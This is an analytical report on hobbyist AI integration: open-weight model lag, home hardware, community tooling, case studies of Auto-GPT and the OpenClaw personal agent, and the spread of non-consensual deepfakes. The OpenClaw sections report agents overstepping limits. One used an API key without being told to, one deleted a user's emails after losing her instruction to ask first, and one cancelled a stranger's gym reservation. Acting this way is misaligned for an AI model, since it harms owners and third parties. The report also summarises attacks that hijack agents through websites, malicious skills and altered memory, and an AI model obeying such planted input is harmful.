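Some people expected the lag to have disappeared by now. The lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), by the founder of an AI company, fitted a straight line to that lag, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

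Raschka put the lag on that day at 93 days. This is not a strict test of the forecast, because Raschka used the Progress Index and the forecast used the Intelligence Index, whose tests change between versions. The Intelligence Index also gives little sign that the forecast was on track. According to Mozilla, closed models held the top four places on the Intelligence Index on 1 September 2026, and the best open model was three points behind the leader.

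Dborin did not believe the line. In the same post, Dborin repeated the calculation for all 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis publishes and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Most of the apparent progress came from coding, where open models had gone from 15 months behind to a month or two. On most other tests the lag had grown moderately.

Mozilla's figures could produce a similar forecast. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This extrapolation assumes that closed developers will keep to their old pace, and the lag can reach zero only if an open model at least equals the best closed one on the day it comes out.

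For hobbyist integration, the result for coding probably matters more than the average. An agent that joins programs together mostly writes and runs code, so an amateur building one with an open model may be only a month or two behind someone using a closed model. Amateurs building other things would have to wait longer. Mozilla reports that on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. An assistant that searches years of family email at once would run into that weakness unless its builder stored the emails in a database and gave the model only the relevant ones.

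### What runs on a home computer

The leading open models are far too large for a home computer. Raschka's model gallery lists Amazon Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take up 550 GB, so a hobbyist would need 18 gaming cards with 32 GB of memory each to hold them. The lag for someone with a single card is therefore longer than the lag for open models overall.

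In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single RTX 5090, the top gaming card, matched the best closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost less than $2,500. In Epoch AI's data, a 30-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, almost eight months earlier. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

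In September 2026, according to Mozilla, the best model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on one graphics processor was 23 points below. Some data-centre cards hold much more than 32 GB, so the gap for a gaming card could be wider. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, Alibaba's model was 16 points below the leader, GPT-5, but Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, so the two gaps are not comparable. Epoch AI's estimate of the delay is more than a year old, but it is still the more direct measure of how long a person with one card has to wait.

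Home hardware has also become more expensive. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) puts the price of a powerful enough card, such as the 24 GB RTX 4090, at $1,599 or more in early 2023 and close to $3,399 in 2026. The price per gigabyte of memory rose from about $67 to $142. Higher prices delay the first of the five dates, so a capability that fits on one card may still reach most people later than the benchmark figures imply.

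A cheaper option is to keep the weights in the computer's ordinary memory and run the model on the main processor. The computer has to read billions of weights to produce each token, and moving them often takes longer than the arithmetic. A small model can run acceptably this way, but a large one is slow.

Many hobbyists will instead rent an open model from a company that runs it on its own servers. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were open-weight. Prices can also rise, as when DeepSeek raised its charge for output by 2.3 to 4.6 times that month.

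Someone who rents access to an open model instead of running it at home depends on a company that can refuse them service. A refusal matters less than it would with a closed model, because the customer can move to another company that offers the same weights. The customer could also buy or rent enough hardware to run a private copy, at a cost that few hobbyists would accept but an organised criminal group might.

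### Time to prepare

While a capability exists only in closed models, people have time to prepare for its spread. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2025) calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

Toner points out that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability gets much cheaper. A rule about the frontier therefore has to cover only a few enormous computing clusters, but a rule about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, has to cover more people every year. Toner compares the latter problem to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until officials had to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of it.

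Toner therefore argues for using the buffer to prepare, rather than trying to keep dangerous abilities out of general reach indefinitely. Operators of power and water systems could improve their security, software firms could use the best closed models to find weaknesses, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Toner, who is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity, offers these only as examples. AISI similarly describes the lag in hacking ability as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

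The buffer can be longer than the lag because Toner counts it from when experts can clearly forecast a capability, which may be before any model has it. Better forecasts can lengthen the buffer, and trials that measure how much AI helps novices are one source of them. Delaying wide availability can also lengthen it, and Toner supports the current practice of keeping new frontier models closed for some months or years.

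How long defenders have depends on what "wide availability" means. On AISI's figures, they have four to seven months before anyone with enough money can download a model as good at hacking as today's best closed ones. If Epoch AI's estimate for home hardware also holds for hacking, they have up to a year before such a model runs on a single gaming graphics card. They may have longer before someone turns it into a program that an unskilled person can use, which is the stage that matters most for the violent groups Cronin studied.

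Hobbyists can shorten the buffer without any new model. Toner acknowledges that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Connecting a model to tools, as hobbyists do, can have that effect. A benchmark of the model alone would not detect the improvement, so the published lag may overstate the delay for people who are good at integration.

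Amateur builds can also give defenders some warning. If someone builds a harassment tool on a closed model, the same design will probably work with downloaded weights a few months later, when no provider can shut it down. Safeguards trained into the open model are unlikely to stop it, since they barely slowed AISI's tests. Defenders can use those months to study the original tool and prepare for the open-weight version.

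Toner acknowledges that adaptation may not be enough. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a year or two, or if infrastructure operators are very slow to change, attackers could do great damage before societies adapt. The argument also leaves aside the danger that people lose control of AI systems, where Toner is much less confident that societies can adapt as they go.

### Who runs open models, and why

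Benchmarks show when a build becomes possible, but they don't describe the people who do the building. The best source on these people is the study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA by Lee and colleagues, who collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from 10 March 2023 to 30 January 2025.

There were too many posts to read closely, so the researchers used a program to sort them into 56 topics by similarity and kept the 23 relevant to their questions. From those they took the most-commented posts and removed threads that were only about closed models, operating-system problems or particular consumer hardware. This left 134 posts, 55 about openness and adoption and 79 about development. One researcher labelled the discussions by theme, and the team met regularly to question the labels.

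The study shows the range of reasons members give, but not how common each one is. Choosing the most discussed threads favours subjects that people argue about. Only 9.2% of the forum's commenters wrote in these threads, and half of those wrote a single comment. Leaving out threads about particular hardware probably makes hardware look like a smaller obstacle than it was. The posts also predate most of the models and coding agents that hobbyists now use.

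Besides reliability, privacy and cost, members valued freedom from developers' content rules. They complained about "paternalistic" filters, and many preferred "uncensored" models, which other members had retrained to stop refusing requests. They used these for purposes such as horror stories and erotic role-play. Members generally did not think that open models made misuse much worse, since they believed there would always be bad actors. One person wanted a local model for therapy work because sending patients' words to a company would breach their privacy.

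Low running costs also encouraged people to experiment, as von Hippel's theory would predict. Once hobbyists own the hardware, another hundred attempts cost them only electricity, while API users pay for every attempt, including the failures.

Many members sold custom systems, retrained models or installation on a business's own computers. These sellers resemble the kayakers who began making boats for other people, and they are the obvious place to look for the third of the five dates, when the first small-scale seller appeared.

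Besides the difficulty of installation, members said that open models were weaker in languages other than English and in knowledge of other cultures, and that closed services were cheaper for very long texts. A larger survey, by Mozilla in 2026, suggests that model quality is now a minor obstacle. Of the 1,411 developers asked about their problems with open models, 27% cited infrastructure or computing costs, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance and 23% complex deployment. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. Many of these developers were professionals, and compliance hardly matters to a hobbyist, but cost, maintenance and setup affect anyone who runs a model. Closing the open-weight lag would therefore leave most of these problems unsolved.

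### How partial builds become shared tools

Members of r/LocalLLaMA often shared useful but unfinished work, which others completed. One member posted WizardVicunaLM, a retrained model, and described the new training method, but could not afford to train larger versions. Other members donated computing power, trained models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared them in compressed forms that ran on home machines.

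Lee and colleagues found the same pattern with software. When updates to the programs that run models kept breaking older model files, members pushed for a common file format, GGUF, and one of them started a separate, more stable program, KoboldCpp. After members complained that nobody could compare tools for answering questions from a set of documents, another member built AutoRAG, which helps standardise the testing. The makers of a voice assistant and of PocketPal, an app that runs a model on a phone, kept their code private at first, then published it after an enthusiastic response.

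These cases fit Baldwin and von Hippel's account of an open community, but they qualify the claim that amateurs have little reason to help other people adopt their designs. On the forum, thanks and praise encouraged members to do dull work such as testing and fixing compatibility. But the study began with the most discussed threads, so it was bound to find projects that had attracted help and would miss someone who posted a tool and got two replies. It also cannot show how many members built something useful at home and never posted it, which in Finland was true of about 93% of household designs.

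### Adapting models and originating them

Amateurs rarely make new models. Schneider and Abraham (2025), in *AI Exchange Platforms*, examined 26 sites where people share or sell models and AI applications, including Hugging Face (about 400,000 listings) and Civitai (about 230,000). They found no innovative models from outside organisations and academic publications. Hobbyists often rewrote published models for other software and adjusted existing ones, and other people used the results heavily. On Civitai, for example, hobbyists had retrained open image models to produce many kinds of picture.

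This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers browsed the sites as buyers and sellers would, and could not have checked hundreds of thousands of entries by hand. They also counted preprints, which are posted before peer review, as academic publications, so an amateur who described a new model in a preprint would not count as an exception.

*From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a much larger comparison of about 1.43 million software projects on GitHub and 1.44 million models on Hugging Face. Among the people who changed the files of models published by organisations, 79.6% belonged to the organisation, 19.4% worked for Hugging Face, and about 1% were outsiders. By contrast, an earlier study found that outsiders made 56.7% of the changes in company-owned software projects.

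Only 9% of participants in discussions about the models belonged to the publishing organisation. On GitHub, 42.7% of messages reported bugs and 28.2% suggested improvements, while on Hugging Face 40% asked for help with using the model and 22.3% reported how well it performed. One user described a small example of hobbyist integration, connecting a model to local Excel spreadsheets to build a tool that sorts text by sentiment.

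Ye and Zhou interviewed ten people who had worked on both software and models to find out why. A programmer can read a changed line of code and judge it, but a changed set of weights is billions of altered numbers with no readable meaning. A team cannot assign different layers of a model to different groups, because the layers only work together. Checking an improvement may also take a large cluster of processors. Baldwin and von Hippel expect firms, not users, to make a design under these conditions. Amateurs work on the systems around a base model, which are easy to divide.

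The number of amateur models on these sites therefore shows how widely people adapt models, but it is a poor measure of how capable amateurs are. The latest base model released by a firm still limits what those models can do. If firms stopped publishing weights, hobbyists could keep improving tools and retraining the models they had, but the gap to closed models would probably grow.

### From one programmer's tool to a company's

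Running a model at home also takes software, and the development of the most important program, llama.cpp, followed part of the sequence seen in kayaking. Georgi Gerganov wrote it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA models on an ordinary processor and memory, when Meta's own code was written for an expensive Nvidia card. Popular programs for running models at home, such as Ollama and LM Studio, now rely on it.

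Lee, Li and Widder linked the 7,681 changes that the project's maintainers had accepted by March 2026 to the employers of the people who wrote them. In the first quarters, individuals with no identified company made about 65% of the changes. By 2026 their share had fallen to about 30%, as company engineers and the core team made a larger share. The project was growing, so the number of amateur contributions may not have fallen. Some of these individuals may also have had an employer that their GitHub profiles did not list.

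Processor makers, who had hardware to sell, contributed code that made it work well. By 2026, Nvidia engineers were making about half of the changes to a part of the program meant to work on any manufacturer's card, and some of their additions work only on Nvidia's. The companies that make the models contributed far less. Across 69 model families, the median number of changes by a model's own developer was zero, and developers made only 6.7% of the changes overall. Core maintainers made 34.4%, and people of unknown affiliation made 30.2%. Volunteers and a small core team therefore did much of the work that made companies' models usable at home.

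Gerganov founded a company in June 2023 to support the project, with outside investors but no clear business model. In February 2026 the core team joined Hugging Face as full-time employees. The project took about 35 months to move from one programmer to an established firm. This is not a lead time in the sense used here, because Hugging Face took over the existing tool rather than launching a comparable product. The code remains free under the same licence, so anyone who dislikes the new arrangement can develop their own copy, as the maker of KoboldCpp did earlier.

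Lee, Li and Widder argue that running models at home gives people independence from cloud providers but makes them dependent on whoever controls the steps that come before running a model. A typical hobbyist finds a model on Hugging Face, downloads it in a format that Hugging Face's engineers helped develop, and may load it through a feature that fetches models from the site automatically. If the company removed a model from the site, newcomers would have a much harder time finding and installing it, but the company could not remove the copies people already have.

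## Case reports of personal agents and face-swap video

Amateurs assembled personal agents and face-swap video from AI parts, and both have spread far enough to leave a record with dates. Personal agents do tasks on their owners' computers and accounts, and face-swap video puts one person's face on another person's body. The best-known personal agent, OpenClaw, began as one developer's unpaid project. An earlier agent, Auto-GPT, drew about as much attention but did little useful work. An anonymous programmer's Reddit posts started the spread of face-swap videos, now called deepfakes.

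### Auto-GPT

Toran Bruce Richards, who ran a small video game company, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, sixteen days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Chatbots of the time answered a message and then waited for the next one. Auto-GPT took a goal from its user, prompted GPT-4 for a plan, carried out a step such as searching the web or saving a file, then sent GPT-4 the result and prompted it for the next step. It repeated this until the model marked the goal as met or the user stopped it. Later agents work in much the same way.

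Within about a month, more than 100,000 people had given Auto-GPT a star on GitHub, a public bookmark that takes one click. Far fewer got useful work out of it. It often repeated a step it had already finished or wandered off into a side task. It was also expensive, because GPT-4 had to reread the record of earlier steps every time. In April 2023, Han Xiao, who ran the company Jina AI, estimated that a small task of 50 steps cost $14.40, which the user paid whether or not the task succeeded. Each step read 6,400 tokens at $0.03 per thousand and wrote 1,600 at $0.06 per thousand, for a total of about 29 cents.

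Mialon and colleagues (2023) tested Auto-GPT on *GAIA*, a set of 466 questions that usually take several steps to answer but that people find easy. People scored 92% overall. On the easiest questions, Auto-GPT scored 14.4%, against 9.1% for GPT-4 alone. Auto-GPT's loop was supposed to help most with longer tasks, but on the middle level, which needed more steps, it scored 0.4%, against 2.6% for GPT-4 alone.

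Auto-GPT probably never did a job well enough in ordinary use to count as a working build. Its makers raised $12 million in October 2023 and later turned it into a platform where users build their own automated workflows. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, as a preview in February 2025, almost two years after Auto-GPT. Someone who saw Auto-GPT in April 2023 and predicted useful agents within months would have been right that they were coming but badly wrong about when. The parts seemed to be available, but the main one, the model, was not yet good enough at noticing its own mistakes and recovering from them.

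### A build that took an hour

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, was an experienced programmer. He had spent 13 years building a company that made software for displaying PDFs, sold it, and stopped programming for three years. The fullest first-hand account is the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an interview from early 2026 in which Steinberger said he had wanted an AI personal assistant since April 2025. He had loaded his WhatsApp messages into a model and asked what made a particular friendship meaningful, and the answers moved his friends to tears. He then dropped the idea because he assumed that the AI companies would all build such an assistant.

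By November none had built the personal agent he wanted, so he connected WhatsApp to Claude Code. When he sent a message, his program started Claude Code on his Mac, passed it the text and sent the reply back to WhatsApp. This took an hour to build, and adding support for pictures took a few more. He used it heavily on a birthday trip to Marrakesh, for translating and for finding places to go, partly because WhatsApp still worked when the internet connection was poor. The trip is good evidence that the build worked, since he was relying on it away from his desk.

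The hour understates the effort. Steinberger told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had spent months writing small command-line tools, which the assistant could use from the start. Most of its remaining ability came from Claude Code. An amateur without his tools or experience would have needed far longer in 2025, even with the same model.

On the trip, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent a voice message, which the program did not support, and got a sensible answer. The agent had examined the unlabelled file, worked out that it was audio and converted it. It then found an OpenAI key on the computer and used it to have OpenAI transcribe the recording. Steinberger took this as proof that coding ability carries over to general problem-solving. The episode also shows why such an agent is risky, since nobody had told it to use that key.

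Steinberger built the project unpaid and for himself, so it counts as hobbyist integration, and he was a lead user in von Hippel's sense. Like Nightscout, it is evidence of what an expert can do in spare time.

### How the parts fit together

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw's design as of February 2026. Its central program, the gateway, runs continuously on the owner's computer and connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and iMessage. When a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history, the tools the agent may use and any relevant "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular jobs, and sends them to a language model. The agent can write code and run programs on the computer, so it can act on the message as well as answer it.

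A few other parts make it feel like an assistant. It keeps its memory in plain text files and a database that it can search by meaning. Scheduled jobs let it act without a message from the owner. Steinberger gave it a way to stay silent in group chats, where replying to every message would be annoying. The owner chooses the model, which can be rented or an open-weight one running on the same machine.

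Litt's family assistant, Stevens, already had a memory, a scheduler and a chat app in April 2025. OpenClaw added broad control of a computer, and with it the ability to extend itself. Steinberger gave the agent the locations of its own source code and documentation, so users could ask it to change anything they disliked. When critics objected that there was no magic in this, he answered that rearranging existing things and adding a few ideas can be all the magic needed.

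### Five names in ten weeks

Willison (2026) recovered the project's names from the history of its code:

| Date | Name |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Warelay (short for WhatsApp Relay) |
| 3 December 2025 | Clawdis |
| 4 January 2026 | Clawdbot |
| 27 January 2026 | Moltbot |
| 30 January 2026 | OpenClaw |

OpenClaw's lobster theme began as a pun on Claude. In January, Anthropic's lawyers asked the project to change its name, and the community chose Moltbot in a chat at five in the morning, because lobsters grow by moulting. The project later renamed itself OpenClaw. According to its announcement, Moltbot "never quite rolled off the tongue", and this time the project checked for trademarks first.

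The renamings make the project harder to date. A search for "OpenClaw" finds nothing before 30 January 2026, about two months after the program first worked. The project's own history page is also misleading. It uses the final name for events in December 2025, before that name existed, probably because somebody replaced the old names throughout the documentation. Even Willison dated the first change to the code to 25 November in a February post and to 24 November in the later, more careful one.

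The project grew late in this period. On 1 January Steinberger put his agent in a public Discord chat room with no security beyond an instruction to obey only him. People tried to hack it and watched him use it to improve itself. That month he made more than 6,600 changes to the code, running between four and ten agents at once. The project had over 100,000 stars by 30 January and, according to Willison, 196,000 stars and 600 contributors by 15 February.

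Stars do not measure use, and the available figures for use are hard to reconcile. OpenClaw's website cites a Fast Company profile of Steinberger that gives a figure of half a million systems running the software. The announcement of its foundation reports 4.5 million new "claws" every week, or 234 million a year. A claw is therefore presumably a smaller unit than one person's installation, perhaps a single agent or session, so the half million is more useful for judging when mass use began.

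### OpenAI and the foundation

On 15 February 2026, 12 weeks after the first change to the code, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Steinberger was joining the company. Both men described this as a hire, though some users still call it an acquisition. Steinberger wrote that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay "open and independent". He added that he could see OpenClaw becoming a huge company, but he had already spent 13 years building a company and did not want to do it again. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quotes Altman as promising that the project would be housed in a foundation that OpenAI would continue to support.

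The foundation took months to set up. The Information reported that volunteers still ran the project, which had to choose between remaining a hackers' experiment and becoming something companies could rely on. By the summer, the foundation was a registered US non-profit with paid engineers. OpenClaw's announcement lists OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and the University of Michigan among the partners, with the university as the largest donor.

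The project is legally independent of OpenAI, but the two remain close. OpenClaw acknowledges that Steinberger "keeps making the calls", especially the technical ones, while leading a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs. OpenAI is also a major donor and pays for some of the project's use of models. According to the website, donors do not direct the project and it is not an OpenAI product. The code is free for anyone to copy, but the person with the most influence over it works for OpenAI.

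Steinberger's means have changed a great deal, so what he builds now doesn't show what an amateur can build. In October 2026, Cawley (2026) reported how much Steinberger had used models in a single month in *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger claims he spent $10 million in tokens*.

Public interest in OpenClaw has fallen since its peak in March 2026, according to Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*. Development has not slowed. The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (2026) reports that 933 people contributed to version 2.0, released at the end of August, 569 of them for the first time. The release included more than 16,000 sets of changes, about half of all the project had ever accepted. New features include shared sessions for teams, administrator roles and a simpler installation that finds the user's existing AI subscriptions, although some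 model providers have limited how customers can use those subscriptions with OpenClaw. The project began as a tool one person built to text his computer and is becoming office software, though it still has no paid version.

### Whether the amateur build came first

In one sense OpenClaw came well after the firms, which were already selling agents that could carry out tasks in several steps. Claude Code was nine months old when Steinberger connected it to WhatsApp, and his prototype did not work without it. OpenAI had been selling Operator, an agent that uses websites on a customer's behalf, since January 2025.

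The amateur build was early in how people reached that ability and how much they let it touch. A customer of Claude Code sat at a computer and gave it programming work. OpenClaw's owner could send it a message from the street, and it had the owner's files and accounts, a memory that lasted from one conversation to the next and a schedule of its own. The lead time therefore depends on which capability one dates:

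| Capability | Firm's product | Firm's date | OpenClaw's lead, from November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using websites for the customer | Operator (OpenAI) | January 2025 | −10 months |
| Writing and running code on the customer's computer | Claude Code (Anthropic) | February 2025 | −9 months |
| Always-on agent on the owner's machine, reached by chat | NemoClaw (Nvidia) | March 2026 | 4 months |
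| Always-on agent as a large AI company's own service | Dots (OpenAI) | September 2026 | 10 months |

NemoClaw is a borderline case of a comparable product because Nvidia packaged the amateur build rather than developing a rival. One command installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's open models and a layer of security software. Nvidia at first offered NemoClaw only as an early preview. Microsoft followed by the summer with Scout, an always-on office agent that uses OpenClaw's code. Dots comes from the company that employs Steinberger. ClawBeat's *The Battle to Be Your Personal AI Agent Is Here* (2026), a machine-written summary of a WIRED story, describes Dots as a direct competitor to Meta's Muse. Another ClawBeat summary reports that a columnist called a second Meta project "OpenClaw for Normies".

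Four months is much shorter than the years firms took to follow kayakers. Nvidia and Microsoft needed no tooling and could use the code without asking permission, so they skipped most of the design work. Their role was close to that of the "publisher" that *Innovating with Generative AI* described for firms.

These figures depend on how the capability is defined. Litt's assistant, Stevens, was working by April 2025, so the lead time for "a family assistant that runs by itself and is reached by chat" would start seven months earlier than the date in the table.

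Small sellers also moved quickly, though they had little to offer at first. In February 2026 the founder of ai.com, who had paid $70 million for the web address, advertised an easy and secure version of OpenClaw. Willison found that customers could only reserve a name there, and thought it looked like vaporware. The developer Gavriel Cohen created NanoClaw, a smaller agent that Koetsier, in *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer*, presents as an answer to OpenClaw's security problems.

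### Security failures

Those problems probably explain much of the firms' delay. Steinberger told the podcast that he had beaten the start-ups because they took themselves too seriously. He could also publish an agent before building a sandbox, a closed-off space that limits what a program can reach. Doing so would have been much harder for a company with customers to compensate and a reputation to lose.

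The failures came in several forms within weeks:

- **A flaw in the program.** The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* records that researchers at the firm DepthFirst found one in late January 2026. A malicious website could use it to take full control of a user's agent.
- **Harmful add-ons.** Users share skills through a public library called ClawHub. The security firm Koi Security checked 2,857 of them in early February and found 341 that were malicious, or about one in eight. The project then made a deal with VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware.
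- **Agents that went too far.** In February a director of AI alignment at Meta, whose job was to make AI systems do what people intend, watched OpenClaw delete her emails and had to run to her Mac mini to stop it. By her account, the agent had lost her instruction to ask first when it condensed a long conversation. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites the Business Insider report among many others from that month.
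- **Harm to strangers.** In August, Willison quoted an agent that was helping its Australian user with a gym's waiting list. It found that the booking site let anyone cancel other people's reservations, tested this on the person at the front of the queue, and told its user that they had moved up a place.

Some of these weaknesses have simple remedies. Steinberger's team fixed the flaw that DepthFirst found, and a library can scan its add-ons. Others are harder to fix. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 kinds of attack on a working copy of OpenClaw with each of four leading models and concluded that the weaknesses lie in the design of such agents. An agent is useful because of its memory, the new skills it gains and its access to its owner's accounts, and an attacker who can alter any of these can misdirect it. A better model reduces that risk but does not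 remove it.

In OpenClaw's own account, Steinberger accepts that nothing with tools, credentials and add-ons is safe by default. He argues that being open quickly made the project safer, because the companies that use it now help to secure it. Version 2.0 partly supports that argument, since it has stronger sandboxing and approval controls, but Franzen notes that users may not get them unless they change the settings. Many hobbyists will not do so, and the official warnings about OpenClaw in 2026 concerned such users.

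The gym case matters most for governing amateurs. The person who lost the place had no contract with anyone involved, and the user may not have asked for the cancellation. When a firm's product causes such a loss, the victim can complain to the firm.

### Face-swap video

In the autumn of 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the performers' faces replaced by those of famous actresses. Samantha Cole reported on the posts for the technology site Motherboard on 11 December 2017. The user told Cole that they were a programmer with an interest in machine learning, not a professional researcher, and that they had used free software and public pictures.

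The components of amateur face-swap video already existed. Google had released its machine-learning software to the public in November 2015, and gamers owned suitable graphics cards. Film studios had long replaced actors' faces by hand, and by 2016 academics had shown that software could convincingly alter faces in video. Snapchat had offered a crude face-swapping filter since early 2016. As with OpenClaw, professionals had the underlying ability first, and an amateur put it into a form that other amateurs could copy.

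Other hobbyists quickly copied the face-swap method. In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, a free program for people who could not write code, and in March its developer told the New York Times that people had downloaded it more than 120,000 times. Reddit closed the forum on 7 February, about eight weeks after Cole's report, when it had some 90,000 subscribers. Members had already begun to ask for videos of classmates and former partners. After the closure, the community scattered to other sites, and the free programs remained in circulation.

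Most of the demand was for sexual images of women who had not agreed to them. *The State of Deepfakes*, a report by the security company Deeptrace, counted 7,964 deepfake videos online in December 2018 and 14,678 in September 2019. It found that 96% were pornographic and that all the people in those were women. Four websites devoted to pornographic deepfakes had drawn more than 134 million views. Han and colleagues (2025) later studied the largest such site, which closed in May 2025. By November 2023 it held about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, with 1.5 billion views. Buyers could commission new videos on its forum.

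Unlike most people who give a design away, these makers gained when strangers used it. They earned status on the forums, advertising money from the sites and fees from commissions, and viewers wanted more videos than any one maker could supply. The harm fell on the women in the videos, who had no part in the exchange.

### Apps, paid services and victims

Lawful products took longer to appear. On 30 August 2019 a company linked to Momo, a large Chinese social networking firm, released Zao, which put a user's face into film clips. It reached the top of China's app charts within days. A Ukrainian start-up reported about 70 million downloads of its app Reface by the end of 2020. The lead time from Cole's report to Zao was a little under 21 months.

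Sellers of fake sexual images started without waiting for an established firm to offer the technology. In June 2019 an anonymous developer sold a $50 program that produced fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed women. The developer withdrew it within days of the first press reports, acknowledging that people would misuse it, but copies were already circulating. In 2020 Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, found that a similar service on the messaging app Telegram had led to fake nude images of more than 100,000 women being shared publicly. Most of the women were private individuals. The analysis firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 such services in September 2023.

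These services make still images, which are easier to produce than video. Early videos needed a lot of footage and patience, so they showed film stars. Once a fake took only a few clicks, people began making them of people they knew. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo in 2023, more than 20 girls, some as young as 11, found that schoolmates were sharing fake nude pictures of them. A court gave 15 minors a year's probation. Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries and found that 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share them. Both figures may be low, because people do not always know that such an image of them exists and offenders have reason to deny what they did.

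The Oxford Internet Institute has the best measure of how far amateurs have adopted the tools themselves. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched the public listings of two large model-sharing sites, Hugging Face and Civitai, for image models adapted to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the identifiable people were women, ranging from global celebrities to social media users with fairly small followings. Most of the models were on Civitai, which restricted such content in 2025 under pressure from payment firms.

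The Oxford figures count models and downloads, not victims or images. One famous person may be the subject of dozens of models, one user may download many, and a single download can yield thousands of pictures or none. The researchers inferred what the models were for from titles, tags and descriptions, and not every likeness model serves a sexual purpose. On the other hand, the search missed anything that people trade privately. Downloads averaged about 430 per model, but popularity varied widely. Still, if 2.2% of adults are victims, that is many millions of people, and a list of 35,000 models must miss almost all of them.

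In the case of sexual images, an established firm became involved by accident, because its safeguards were weak. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, asked it to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. By then, people had been using AI in this harmful way for eight years, and most laws against it were only a few years old.

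### Lead times, and builds that fail

The dates for the two cases follow, with ten million users or downloads as the threshold for mass use.

| | Personal agents (OpenClaw) | Face-swap video |
|---|---|---|
| Parts available | February 2025 | About 2016 |
| First working amateur build | November 2025 (Stevens, a simpler one, by April 2025) | Autumn 2017 |
| First small-scale seller | February 2026, announced only | By 2019 |
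| First product from an established firm | March 2026, or September 2026 for a large AI company's own service | August 2019 |
| Mass use | No reliable sign by December 2026 | 2020 |
| Lead time | 4 to 10 months | About 21 months |

Both lead times are shorter than those of the kayak and the home-built insulin system, as expected for software that needs no approval or manufacturing. Lead times may also be getting shorter, but two cases cannot establish that, particularly when the more recent one involved an open project that firms could simply adopt.

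Harm from a capability can begin well before an established firm sells it, so the time until a firm does is the wrong interval to watch. Within about three months of one programmer's posts, face-swap video had a free program that unskilled people could use and a forum with tens of thousands of members. The commercial app Zao came a year and a half later and made no difference to the victims. Unlike the violent groups that Cronin studied, the first harassers did not wait for dependable tools, and their clumsy programs often gave poor results. The much larger number who came later waited until the tools were easy to use.

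Auto-GPT and OpenClaw both passed 100,000 stars within about ten weeks, Auto-GPT sooner, so attention did not help tell them apart. What each builder was adding was a better sign. Claude Code could already do the work when Steinberger connected it to a chat app, so he only had to supply access. Auto-GPT's loop was meant to give GPT-4 an ability the model lacked, and it failed to do so. An observer in either year could have checked whether the central component worked on its own and whether the builder relied on the result every day. The Reddit videos would also have passed this test, because viewers could see that the technique worked. The test was drawn from these three cases, so it still needs to be tried on others.

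These cases leave out most failures, as the product histories do. Amateurs published many agents between 2023 and 2025, and almost all are now forgotten. Even the failure included here, Auto-GPT, is one of the most famous projects in GitHub's history. The Finnish survey, in which producers adopted 5.5% of household designs, is still a better starting point for judging an unknown build than either success. Harmful builds have an additional bias, because a tool that never produced victims would leave almost no trace. The face-swap case therefore cannot show how often such tools fail.

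The dates also don't prove that the amateurs caused what followed. OpenClaw clearly influenced Microsoft's Scout, which uses its code, but OpenAI and Meta might well have released always-on agents in 2026 without it. In April 2025, Steinberger expected the AI companies to build one, and he may have been wrong only about how long they would take.

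## The record of DIY biology and its oversight

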